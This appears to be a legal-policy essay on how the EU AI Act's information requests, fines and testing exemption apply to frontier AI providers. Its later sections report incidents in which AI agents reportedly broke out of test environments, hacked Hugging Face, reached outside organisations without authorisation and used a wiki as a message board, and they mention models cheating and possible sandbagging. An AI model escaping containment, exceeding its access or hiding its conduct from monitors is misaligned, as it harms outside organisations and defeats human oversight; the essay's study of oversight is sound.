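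The 30-day deadline applies to the AI Office, and the provider has no fixed period. If the Office already has the answer, it can pass it on. Otherwise, it must ask the provider and still meet its own deadline. If the Office took a week to draft the request and a week to check the answer, the provider would have about two weeks to respond, and any extension would leave the Office less time.

There is also a gap between Articles 75 and 91. Article 91 lets the Commission request additional information to assess whether the *provider* complies, but the Spanish authority wants to know whether someone else's hiring program does. The Commission can still request the provider's existing technical documentation, which should describe how the provider filtered the data. To request anything further, it would need to connect the question to one of the provider's own duties or rely on the statement in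 Article 75 that access "shall be enforced". A provider that wanted to resist would start with this gap, which will matter more once the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply.

The amendments added another reasoned request, for AI systems that the AI Office itself supervises, such as a chatbot whose maker also built the model. An authority that suspects an infringement can ask the Office to look into it, naming the company, the facts and the provisions at issue. The Office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, its powers over these systems include both voluntary requests and binding decisions.

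### What counts as a bad answer

The Act doesn't define the kinds of bad answer that the Commission can fine under Article 101(1)(b), in the European Commission's text. Applied to the request for twelve cyber test reports, they might be:

- **Silence.** The deadline passes and the provider has sent nothing.
- **Lateness.** All twelve reports arrive a week after the deadline, and the provider had no extension.
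- **Incorrect.** The provider states that the model failed every task in one test, when it solved four.
- **Incomplete.** The provider sends nine reports, and doesn't mention the other three.
- **Misleading.** The provider sends all twelve with a covering note that "no test of the released version found serious risk". This is true, but only because it ran the most worrying test on a nearly identical version a week earlier.

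A provider that answers late or not at all has failed to comply with the request, so whether the Commission can fine it straight away depends on whether the request is binding. A late answer is less serious than none, since the Commission still gets its information, but a week's delay can matter if people are using a dangerous model in the meantime.

An incomplete answer is less serious if the provider admits that it is incomplete. A provider that sends nine of twelve requested reports and says it expects to send the other three on 9 March still falls short of the request, but it doesn't mislead the Commission, which knows what to follow up. If the nine reports arrive without comment, an official may think that there were only nine tests.

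A provider could also send everything requested but make it very hard to use, for example by burying one bad result in 40,000 pages of logs. The procedural regulation requires responses to preliminary findings to be clear and well structured, but there is no such rule for answers under Article 91. The Commission could still argue that the answer was misleading if the provider arranged it so that officials would miss the result.

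A provider can be fined for a defective answer even if its model complies with the Act, but only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A typing error that careful checking would have missed shouldn't lead to a fine, but the same error could be negligent if the provider had the correct figure in the next column and nobody compared the two.

### Three merger cases

No court has yet ruled on a fine under Article 101(1)(b). The closest precedents come from EU merger control, where the Commission can also require companies to answer its questions and has fined them for incorrect or misleading information. Three cases show how it decides whether information is misleading and whether a company was careless.

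When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission twice, in the notification form and in reply to a request for information, that it couldn't reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers to Facebook identities. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information* (2017), the matching was already technically possible in 2014, and Facebook staff knew it.

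The Commission found Facebook at least negligent. It fined the company €110 million, although it said that the false information had not affected its approval of the merger because it had considered the possibility of matching anyway. A provider that gives the AI Office a false figure is therefore unlikely to avoid a fine by showing that the true figure would also have been acceptable.

On 11 January 2017, General Electric notified the Commission that it was buying LM Wind, which makes turbine blades. GE stated in the notification that it was not developing any offshore turbine more powerful than its existing 6-megawatt one. But three weeks earlier, it had written to potential customers offering a 12-megawatt model.

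GE withdrew the notification on 2 February and filed a corrected one eleven days later. The Commission approved the deal without conditions but then fined GE €52 million, because the correction didn't undo the infringement.

In *Case M.8436* (2019), the European Commission found GE negligent for several reasons. The questions were standard, and GE had a lot of experience with merger forms. GE had described its competitors' future turbines at length, so it clearly understood what the Commission wanted. The Commission had asked repeatedly about GE's plans, and GE's lawyer had signed a declaration that the form was correct.

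A large AI company would have similar trouble claiming that it misunderstood a question about dangerous capabilities, especially if it had published comparisons of its model with rival models.

GE argued that the Commission should have asked more questions if it had doubts. The Commission replied that GE was responsible for providing correct information. This matters for AI models because officials often won't know enough about a company's internal testing to ask the right follow-up question.

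GE had also answered an earlier information request with four internal documents, all from before its management supposedly rejected the turbine project, and had mentioned the rejection five times. The Commission thought this answer understated how far the project had advanced, but treated it only as context and fined GE for the notification form. The decision is therefore a good guide to negligence, but a less direct precedent for answers to information requests.

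The Sigma-Aldrich case is more directly relevant, because two of its three infringements were replies to information requests. In 2015 the German company Merck was buying Sigma-Aldrich, an American chemicals company, and the Commission wanted part of Sigma-Aldrich's business sold to a competitor, along with the related research. Sigma-Aldrich was developing a "smart" bottle cap for that business with a Swiss firm, and didn't want to give up the cap.

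The Commission asked Sigma-Aldrich whether it had any research agreements with third parties relating to the products in question. The company answered that it had no "formal" agreements for its "current" products. *Just How Honest Does One Have to be with the Commission?* (Vande Walle, 2022) describes how the company seems to have arrived at this answer. After an evening call that included specialist competition lawyers, it began to distinguish research on products from research on packaging and classed the cap as packaging, but it never told the Commission about the distinction.

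The Commission found that Sigma-Aldrich had done this intentionally and fined it €7.5 million in May 2021. A committee of member-state experts agreed that the company had acted "intentionally or at least negligently" (European Commission, 2021).

Vande Walle contrasts this with American perjury law, under which a literally true answer is not perjury even if the witness means to mislead. Lawyers for a Californian AI company may be used to that standard, but it would be a poor guide to EU law. Suppose the AI Office asks whether any test found that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, and an informal test of last month's version did. "No formal evaluation of the current version reached that conclusion" would be the kind of answer Sigma-Aldrich was fined for.

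A provider can still interpret an unclear question narrowly, as long as it says so. For example, it could write, "We have taken 'evaluation' to mean tests with a written report, and have left out about 30 informal trials." The Commission can then ask for the rest.

In all three cases, the Commission learned the truth from someone outside it. WhatsApp announced its new policy, one of GE's customers wrote to the Commission, and Honeywell, which had bought the business from Sigma-Aldrich, complained that the cap was missing. If an AI company left internal tests out of its answer, there would usually be no customer or buyer to notice, and the Commission would instead learn of the omission from an employee, an outside evaluator or a later incident.

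### How large a fine can be

Of the two limits on a fine, 3% of worldwide annual turnover and €15 million, the higher one applies. The percentage therefore sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million:

| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |
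| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | €1.5 billion |

For a company with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine is 15% of turnover, five times the share that a large company risks. Article 101 sets no lower maximum for small companies, but it requires fines to be proportionate.

The turnover is that of "the preceding financial year", presumably the year before the decision. If so, the maximum fine for a company whose revenue doubles every year also doubles with each year the investigation lasts.

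The maximum fine for a misleading answer is 1% of turnover in merger control and 3% under the AI Act. Actual fines can be much lower. GE, which had a turnover of about €103 billion in 2018, could have been fined just over €1 billion but was fined €52 million, about 5% of the maximum. The same share for an AI company with a turnover of €50 billion would be €75 million, though this is only an illustration because the Commission has no formula for these fines. Vande Walle looked for an explanation of why Sigma-Aldrich was fined so much less than Facebook and GE, and found none in the decision.

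Under Article 101, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement when setting a fine, along with any commitments the provider has made, including under the Code of Practice. Merger cases suggest that cooperation also counts in a provider's favour. The Commission took into account that Facebook admitted the infringement and gave up its right to a hearing, while GE declined a similar offer.

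Article 101 also mentions "periodic penalty payments", but only where it explains how to set their amount. In other areas of EU law, these are daily sums that a company owes until it complies, and they would be useful against a provider that doesn't answer. The article never gives the Commission the power to impose them, which looks like a drafting mistake. As the text stands, the Commission can probably only fine a provider that doesn't answer and, if it still doesn't answer, fine it again.

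### When it is too late to fine

A request for information, like an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five-year time limit for fines. Suppose that a provider's infringement ends on 1 October 2026. Leaving aside the rules about weekends and starting days, the dates are:

- If the Commission does nothing, it can no longer impose a fine after 1 October 2031.
- If it sends a request on 1 October 2028, it has until 1 October 2033.
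- If it sends another request on 1 October 2032, the new five years would end in 2037, but the outer limit of ten years applies, and its time runs out on 1 October 2036.

If court proceedings about the Commission's decision last two years, the outer limit becomes 1 October 2038. Once a fine is final, the Commission has a separate five-year period to collect it.

In the Sigma-Aldrich case, the Commission treated each false answer as an instantaneous infringement. If it does the same under the AI Act, the five-year limitation period begins on the day the provider sends a false answer, even if nobody knows it is false. A provider that doesn't answer is arguably committing a continuing infringement, so the period wouldn't begin until it answered.

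The time limit on fines slightly favours providers that give false answers over those that don't answer. A provider could escape a fine for a false answer that stays hidden for five years if the Commission takes no further step in that time. The Commission could argue that providers must correct information they know to be wrong, but the Act doesn't say so explicitly. Five years is still longer than the three the Commission has in merger control.

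It is also unclear which limitation periods a request restarts. The regulation refers to steps taken "in respect of any conduct" that the Commission can fine. A letter about copyright would restart the period for a suspected copyright infringement, but a provider could reasonably argue that it does not restart the period for a separate cybersecurity case.

### What industry asked for

The Commission published a draft of the procedural regulation on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. PPC Land (2026) describes the draft. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) concluded that providers should prepare early because the Commission has broad powers to demand access to models and companies must defend themselves under tight rules.

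CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, wanted more time and more certainty. The table compares the requests in CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) with the draft and the final text:

| Rule | March draft | CCIA Europe's request | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond to preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least four weeks, up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days |
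| Length of the response | 50 pages | Exceptions on a reasoned request | 50 pages |
| Time to object before the Commission discloses a claimed secret | One week | Extensions for many or complex documents | One week |
| Effect of an investigative step on the five years | Starts them again | Only pauses them | Starts them again |
| Which steps have this effect | An open list | A closed list | An open list |
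| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | Only with significant new evidence | Phrase removed, but still an open list of grounds |

The Commission lengthened the response time from two weeks to three but conceded little else on timing. CCIA Europe argued that four weeks to two months would match normal practice in competition cases. Three weeks is short for answering a technical case that officials may have spent a year building, although the Commission can set a longer period or grant an extension.

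It is doubtful whether a provider that has a week to object to the disclosure of several hundred documents can get an extension. Article 13 lets the Commission extend deadlines that it sets itself, but the regulation sets this one.

The association's proposal on limitation periods would have weakened the Commission considerably. If a request only paused the five-year period, the Commission would have to decide how long each pause lasted, and a slow investigation could run out of time. But a company can now face up to ten years of uncertainty about a model it may have stopped offering after one year.

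In its response, CCIA Europe didn't ask for a minimum period for answering information requests, and the final regulation doesn't contain one. The Commission must give a provider it has formally accused at least 21 days to reply, but for a request under Article 91 it can set any deadline it considers reasonable, even if the provider has to find and check thousands of test records.

CCIA Europe had more success on real-time information sharing. The draft let the Commission decide alone how a provider should share information in real time through a software connection. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to remove the provision or consult providers. Under the final text, the Commission may invite the provider to propose another method before it decides.

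## The first requests, August to December 2026

Many of the questions the Commission later asked arose from two incidents in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests that should have kept them away from real systems (AFP, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

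Anthropic's disclosure came on 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was taking on another 38 people to monitor AI companies. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that the Commission was already in talks with both companies about the incidents.

The Commission hasn't published its requests or a list of the companies that received them. Public information about the requests comes from officials' remarks, press reports and Mätzler's article.

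### Late August: safety questions for some, copyright questions for many

Mätzler dates the first requests to Monday 24 August. This fits Virkkunen's statement to Euractiv two days later that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

Some later dates in the press are when the requests were announced, not when they were sent. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) dates the requests to 29 August in its summary, but its main text gives that as the day Virkkunen confirmed them. She posted about them on LinkedIn that weekend. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had sent requests to more than 30 companies. AFP describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

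Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier described two strands of requests, one covering safety and security and the other focusing more on copyright and transparency, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), which cites Agence Europe.

Reports disagree about how many companies received which questions. Euractiv reported that more than 30 companies received copyright questions, while the safety questions went to some developers of the "most advanced" models. But *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cites a spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received questions about safety, security and how they train their models.

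Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, which helps reconcile the two. The figure of 30 therefore probably includes every company that received any request. Fewer would have had to answer the detailed safety questions, and the Commission hasn't published that number.

### September: a sharper tone, but no names

The Commission named no recipients in August or September. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately. Huxiu lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients. There was some reason to doubt this at the time, because the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, according to the Agence Europe report, and the Commission said it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic.

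On 5 September OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Regnier wouldn't say when it had arrived. The date matters because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay.

At a press briefing on 11 September, Regnier said it was "high time" for the providers to get their advanced models under control and added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

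### October: the Commission names OpenAI and Anthropic

Virkkunen confirmed in an interview with European news agencies that the Commission had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported this on 9 October. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) adds that several Chinese companies had received binding requests, without naming them. It is unclear whether Virkkunen or the reporter chose the word "binding", so the word is weak evidence on whether a "simple request" obliges a provider to answer.

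On the same day, Virkkunen opened a special meeting of the scientific panel. According to the European Commission, the panel discussed incidents in which developers had lost control of models, and whether it is still possible to monitor models properly. It also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), her opening remarks described the first requests, which had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered three topics, beginning with security. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen listed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", presumably the same three topics, but named no companies.

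Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) connected the requests that OpenAI and Anthropic received with the summer's incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the story, the AI Office sent the requests after it found that the documents the two companies had supplied voluntarily were insufficient.

No official has confirmed that judgment on the record, and it is unclear which documents the Office meant or what they lacked. The judgment also would not justify a compliance evaluation under Article 92, which can be based only on the answers to the formal requests.

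Experts on the scientific panel also had concerns, according to the same story. They told Virkkunen that leading labs were investing in ever more powerful models while their cybersecurity and safety practices were inadequate. They also worried that many incidents might go unreported.

OpenAI and Anthropic received their requests in October, according to Bloomberg, as relayed in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). If that is right, the requests went out in the first nine days of the month, since Virkkunen confirmed them on the 9th, and the two companies may have received nothing formal in August. It remains unconfirmed whether the August group included either company, or Google, Meta or Mistral.

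### November and December: more questions, and talk of proceedings

In November, Uuk summarised a report by Maximilian Henning of Rapporteur that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for additional information. A spokesperson said the questions covered how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The Commission also wanted to know about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

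This may have been a second round of requests or a fuller description of the October ones. It overlaps with Bloomberg's account of October, in which the Commission reportedly wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any organisations in the EU. The word "additional" suggests a second round, but it could also mean in addition to the documents the companies had already volunteered.

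On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. People familiar with the matter said that proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. But a spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the companies' replies.

Both companies have answered, and the Commission has announced no proceedings and no finding that either broke the law. Some headlines from October describe the companies as under investigation, which is fair in the ordinary sense of the word, but the Commission had not opened the formal proceedings that can lead to a fine.

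### The questions and the duties they test

The table combines what officials and reporters have disclosed about the questions. The wording of the requests isn't public, and matching the questions to duties requires some interpretation.

| Subject | What the Commission wanted to know | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | How the provider stops people or AI from stealing the model | Cybersecurity, Article 55(1)(d) |
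| Escape | Whether models run in environments they can't break out of | Assessing and mitigating systemic risk, Article 55(1)(b) |
| Outside evaluators | How much access they get, and what the provider does with their safety advice | Model evaluation, Article 55(1)(a), and mitigation |
| Monitoring | How the provider monitors use of the model after release | Mitigation, and tracking serious incidents under Article 55(1)(c) |
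| Copyright | How the provider complies with EU copyright rules | Copyright policy and training-data summary, Article 53(1)(c) and (d) |
| Incidents | How many there were, and where the EU was affected | Tracking and reporting serious incidents |
| Changes since the incidents | What is different about risk assessment, security and safety practices | Mitigation and cybersecurity |
| Ability to monitor new models | Whether frontier models are becoming harder to monitor | Assessing systemic risk |

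**Theft and escape.** Virkkunen told Euractiv that the security questions were mainly about preventing humans or AI from stealing the model. They also cover the physical protection of the infrastructure. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes the questions as closer scrutiny of the operational side of model security. A provider would have to explain who can copy the model's weights and how it would notice if someone did.

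Data-centre security that prevents the theft of a model doesn't necessarily stop the model from escaping or protect Hugging Face from it. Article 55(1)(d) requires cybersecurity "for" the model and its infrastructure, so it covers escape less clearly than theft. The duty to mitigate systemic risk is a better basis for questions about escape, because the European Commission counts both loss of control and cyber offence among those risks. The two duties overlap if a model copies its own weights to an outside server, which is both a theft and an escape.

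Article 55 doesn't explicitly require a provider to use outside evaluators, so a company that hasn't signed the Code of Practice could say it used none without admitting a breach. A signatory would need to justify that answer.

The question about what providers do with outside advice could be more revealing. If an evaluator warned in March that a test environment had an open internet connection, and a model used that connection in June, the provider could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen the problem. Ignoring the warning could also make a breach negligent.

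**Monitoring after release.** Article 55 doesn't explicitly require providers to monitor what their users do. But a provider can't report incidents it never notices, or judge whether its safeguards work without some idea of how people use the model. Monitoring is harder for a company that publishes its model's weights, because it can't see what people do with their own copies. It would have to explain what else it does to limit the risk.

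The November question about monitoring seems to have been more about the models' behaviour than their users'. A risk assessment that relies on monitoring becomes less reliable if developers can no longer tell what a model is doing during a long task. The scientific panel discussed this in October, a few weeks before the question became public, but the Commission hasn't linked the two.

**Copyright.** The Commission can check for itself whether a company has published a training-data summary, so a formal request mainly sets a deadline and puts the company's explanation on record. Euractiv reports that many companies had published little or nothing.

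The Commission has more to learn about copyright policies, because only a company can explain how its crawlers apply any policy of respecting websites' opt-outs and what it does about data bought from others.

The AI Office can compare the number of incidents a company discloses with the number of reports it has filed. If a company discloses nine incidents but has filed reports on only two, it needs to explain why the other seven weren't serious enough to report.

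Asking where the EU was affected also helps the Commission argue that the Act applies to the summer's incidents. That argument depends partly on the incidents' effects in the EU, which the companies know more about than the Commission does.

The question about changes in risk assessment is harder to avoid. If nothing has changed, the company needs to explain why an escape it presumably hadn't expected gave it no reason to reconsider its assessment. The Commission may ask whether the earlier assessment was adequate if a lot has changed.

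### Does the Act apply to a model in testing?

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act until the model reaches the market. Both summer incidents happened during tests. If the exemption covers those tests, the Commission may have no breach to pursue.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". The argument has four steps:

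1. The Act doesn't apply to the testing of a model before its release.
2. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing models that they hadn't yet released in the EU.
3. A model's escape from a test is not a release.
4. The Act therefore doesn't apply to the incidents, and the AI Office can't enforce it over them.

The first step closely follows the text of Article 2(8). The second depends on the facts and on what counts as the same model. Euronews reports that both incidents happened before the models reached the EU market. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a provider's update as part of the same model, so if either company was testing an update to a model it already sold, the Commission could argue that the model was already on the market.

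The third step seems right. Under the Act, a company places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. OpenAI didn't supply anything to Hugging Face. The Act can also cover an AI system that a company puts into service, but that means supplying it for its intended purpose. Scannell calls it "a bit of a stretch" to apply this to an agent that escapes during development.

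Huxiu reaches a similar result from the Act's definitions, without relying on Article 2(8). The definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced in SpringLex's *Preamble Recitals*, excludes models still in research or development, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market. So before release, Chapter V arguably has no "general-purpose AI model" or "provider" to regulate. The Commission would have to overcome this argument as well as the exemption.

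### The Commission's answer

An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a reading based on effects. It accepts more of the lawyers' argument than one might expect:

1. The Commission won't enforce the Act during the testing phase.
2. Once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, the Act becomes enforceable.
3. The Hugging Face incident affected the EU market, because the platform operates globally and the incident affected customers in the EU.
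4. The Commission can therefore enforce the Act over that incident.

According to Euronews, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is a good argument for a law that covers escapes, but it doesn't show that the AI Act is that law. The second step is the weak point, because the exemption ends when a company releases a model, and Article 2(8) has no rule that ends it when the model affects the market. Scannell thinks the lawmakers never envisaged agents escaping during tests.

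The Commission has some better arguments in the text. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. If the Act did not apply before release, the word "development" would have little effect. EU courts also tend to read exemptions narrowly. Virkkunen took the broad view, saying that the Act "covers the whole life cycle" of the most capable models, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

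Her statement and the official's are hard to reconcile if taken literally, since testing is part of a model's life cycle. One way to reconcile them is to distinguish the test from the company's duties for models it has already released. Both OpenAI and Anthropic sell advanced models in the EU, so they already have to assess and mitigate risks. An escape may be evidence that a company does this badly, even if the Act doesn't regulate the test itself.

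Bloomberg's sources made a similar argument in December, saying that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument is stronger when the tested model is closely connected to a released one. If a company tests all its models in the same environment and an unreleased one breaks out, the weakness it used also affects the testing of the released models, so the Commission can fairly question those models' risk assessments. If the unreleased model ran in a separate facility with its own team, the connection would be much weaker.

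This seems a safer basis for a case than the effects-based reading, because the Commission wouldn't need to show that an escape counts as a release. But it would have to prove a flaw in how the company managed the risks of a released model, and the harm to Hugging Face wouldn't be enough.

Some scholars also read the Act more broadly than Scannell does. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are out of scope. Recital 97 supports this, since under it the duties for models shouldn't apply to purely internal use only if that use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. But recitals can't override the articles, and a test is easier to defend as exempt than a company's everyday internal use of an unreleased model.

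Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face incident reportable under the Act but thinks future incidents may not be. OpenAI notified the hack under the Act, which counts slightly against the view that the Act had nothing to do with it. But a company may report an incident as a precaution, so the notification doesn't settle whether OpenAI was required to make it.

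### The exception for tests in real-world conditions

The exemption in Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. At first sight, this could resolve the dispute in the Commission's favour, since Hugging Face is a real-world setting.

The Act's definition makes that difficult. Testing in real-world conditions means temporarily testing an AI *system* for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For example, a hospital might test a diagnostic tool on real patients. OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to keep their models inside a closed environment, and breaking into other organisations wasn't the intended purpose of either test.

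The Commission could reply that the exception exists to protect people whom a test might harm, and that they need this protection just as much when the developer never meant to involve them. It could also argue that a test in an environment with a working internet connection is not a simulation, whatever the developer believed. That argument is stronger if the developer knew about the connection. If a company deliberately gave an agent access to live websites to see how it performed, this would look much more like testing in real-world conditions, though the definition's reference to AI systems would remain a problem.

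### May the Commission ask in order to find out whether the Act applies?

The Commission can send a request before the dispute over Article 2(8) is resolved, because it often has to establish whether a duty applied before it can assess compliance.

Whether the Act applies in the Hugging Face case depends on facts that OpenAI holds, including whether the model was new or an update, whether any customer had already used it, what it could connect to, and whom in the EU the incident affected. If a company could refuse to answer until the Commission had proved that the Act applied, it could protect itself by withholding the evidence needed for that proof. The "could reasonably suppose" test from Meta's competition case would probably favour the Commission here too.

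The objection is that this reasoning is circular. If the Act doesn't apply to an activity, there is no compliance to assess, and a regulator shouldn't be able to extend its powers by asking questions. Article 91 also lets the Commission question the provider "of the general-purpose AI model concerned", and a company that has never released that model is arguably not its provider.

The Commission can largely avoid this objection by naming a released model in the request and asking how the incident affects that model's risk assessment. OpenAI and Anthropic are undoubtedly providers of their released models. The November questions about changes in risk assessment and safety practices fit this approach, whether or not the Commission chose them for that reason.

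Whether the Commission can demand information probably depends on what it asks for. A request for a few facts about the model's status and the incident's effects is easy to justify as a way to decide whether the Act applies, even if it turns out not to. A demand for all training and test records of an unreleased model is harder to justify, because most of those records wouldn't help with that decision.

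A company that doubts the Commission's power can answer the request while disputing that the Act covers the incident. Refusing to answer is riskier, since a court might decide years later that the request was valid. Giving a false answer would be riskier still. However, if the request concerned only exempt testing, the company could argue that the Commission had no power to send it and so can't fine the company for the answer.

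OpenAI and Anthropic have replied, but it isn't public whether either reserved its position on Article 2(8). If the Commission opens proceedings and sends preliminary findings, it will have to identify the duty it believes each company breached, and choose between the effects-based reading and a case built on models already on the market.

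## What the answers can show about a provider's risk assessment

When a provider answers the Commission's questions, officials have to work out whether it assessed its models' risks properly. That depends on how the provider reached its conclusion as well as whether the conclusion was right, because a provider can guess correctly that its model is safe or miss a risk despite careful testing.

METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, made this distinction in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August 2026 report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

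An answer to a request can reveal whether a provider assessed its risks properly only if four things are true:

1. The provider recorded its assessment.
2. The request reaches that record.
3. The answer is faithful to it.
4. A reader can judge from paper whether the assessment was adequate.

### Did the provider record it?

Providers that follow the Code of Practice have to justify in a Model Report why they consider the risks acceptable, so some record of their reasoning should exist. Companies also write documents that no rule requires. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from Anthropic's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible, and the company published a separate review by two other members of staff. A request could cover a review like that even if the company had never published it.

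Managers may have approved a model's release in a phone call, with the written justification added afterwards. Even a polished report would then be weak evidence of what they knew when they approved it.

Test logs, drafts and approval emails can help show how a provider assessed risk, because they have dates and people made them for reasons other than answering the request. If a provider approved a release on 10 March and its biological tests finished on 12 March, it can't have relied on the final results. If there is no record at all, the provider will struggle to show that it met its duties.

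### Does the request reach the record?

Article 91 is broad enough to cover almost any record of a risk assessment, but the AI Office has to know what to ask for, and it may not know that a particular test took place.

Even a provider may not find every incident in its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. The search, which relied on an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic discovered these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

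If the Commission had asked in early August how many such incidents there had been, Anthropic could have honestly answered three, because it did not yet know of the fourth. But it found the fourth because it was collecting material for an outsider, so a request from the Commission might also have led Anthropic to it.

The AI Office is less likely to miss something if it first asks for a list of every evaluation the provider started on the model, including abandoned ones. The list should give the dates, the version tested, who ran the test and where the results are. Officials can then choose which records to request. They should also ask how the provider searched, since an answer of "none found" means little if the search didn't cover the places where records were likely to be.

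### Is the answer faithful?

A provider risks a fine for a misleading answer, and several of its employees will usually know the truth. There is also some evidence that answers to specific questions are useful. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its test results for GPT-5 were not misleading. But METR also used AI to review the model's reasoning. This review helped it determine that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and exposed many cases of cheating.

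A company with a serious problem has the most reason to hide it, and a fine won't deter a company that doesn't expect to be caught. The best response is to ask for facts that can be checked against records other people hold. A provider that claims to have run 1,000 attempts at a test should have computing logs for them. If an outside firm ran the attempts, it should have its own copy of the results. A false answer is harder to maintain when it has to match records that several people made months earlier.

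A provider's answers can be misleading when the provider is itself mistaken. A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, that went unnoticed by Anthropic for eleven months. The company later revised its assessment of some chemical and biological risks for that period. Before it found the gap, it could have answered every question about the classifier in good faith and still been wrong.

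### Can a reader judge adequacy from paper?

Expert reviewers can already tell a stronger case from a weaker one by reading it. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and objected that its argument missed the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public report as a result. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report on Claude Opus 4.6 generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places.

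But a reader mostly sees what the testers thought of. If they gave the model a broken tool and didn't notice, the report will describe a normal test with a reassuringly low score. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight".

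I think this objection is only half right, because documents are much better at exposing a bad assessment than at proving a good one.

A provider's file can reveal some problems without anyone running the model, such as a missing test for an obvious risk or a threshold that the provider raised a week after its model crossed it. A file that looks sensible shows only that the provider describes a sensible method, and there may still be flaws that the description leaves out.

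### What a request can add to a system card

Companies usually publish a system card with a new model, which describes its tests and safeguards. A card is a summary for the public, and the company chooses what goes in it. A request can fill in the rest:

| What to request | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Test settings: tools, time, computing budget, safeguards on or off | Whether the model had a fair chance to show what it can do |
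| Number of attempts and successes for each task | Whether a low average hides a high chance of eventual success |
| Failed, repeated and dropped tests | Whether the company published only the reassuring results |
| Dates and reasons for setting or changing risk thresholds | Whether the company moved a limit because its model had reached it |
| Outside evaluators' full reports | Whether the card left out their warnings |
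| Written objections from staff, and the replies | Whether anyone foresaw the problem, and what managers did about it |
| The release approval and the evidence attached to it | Who accepted the risk, and what they had seen |

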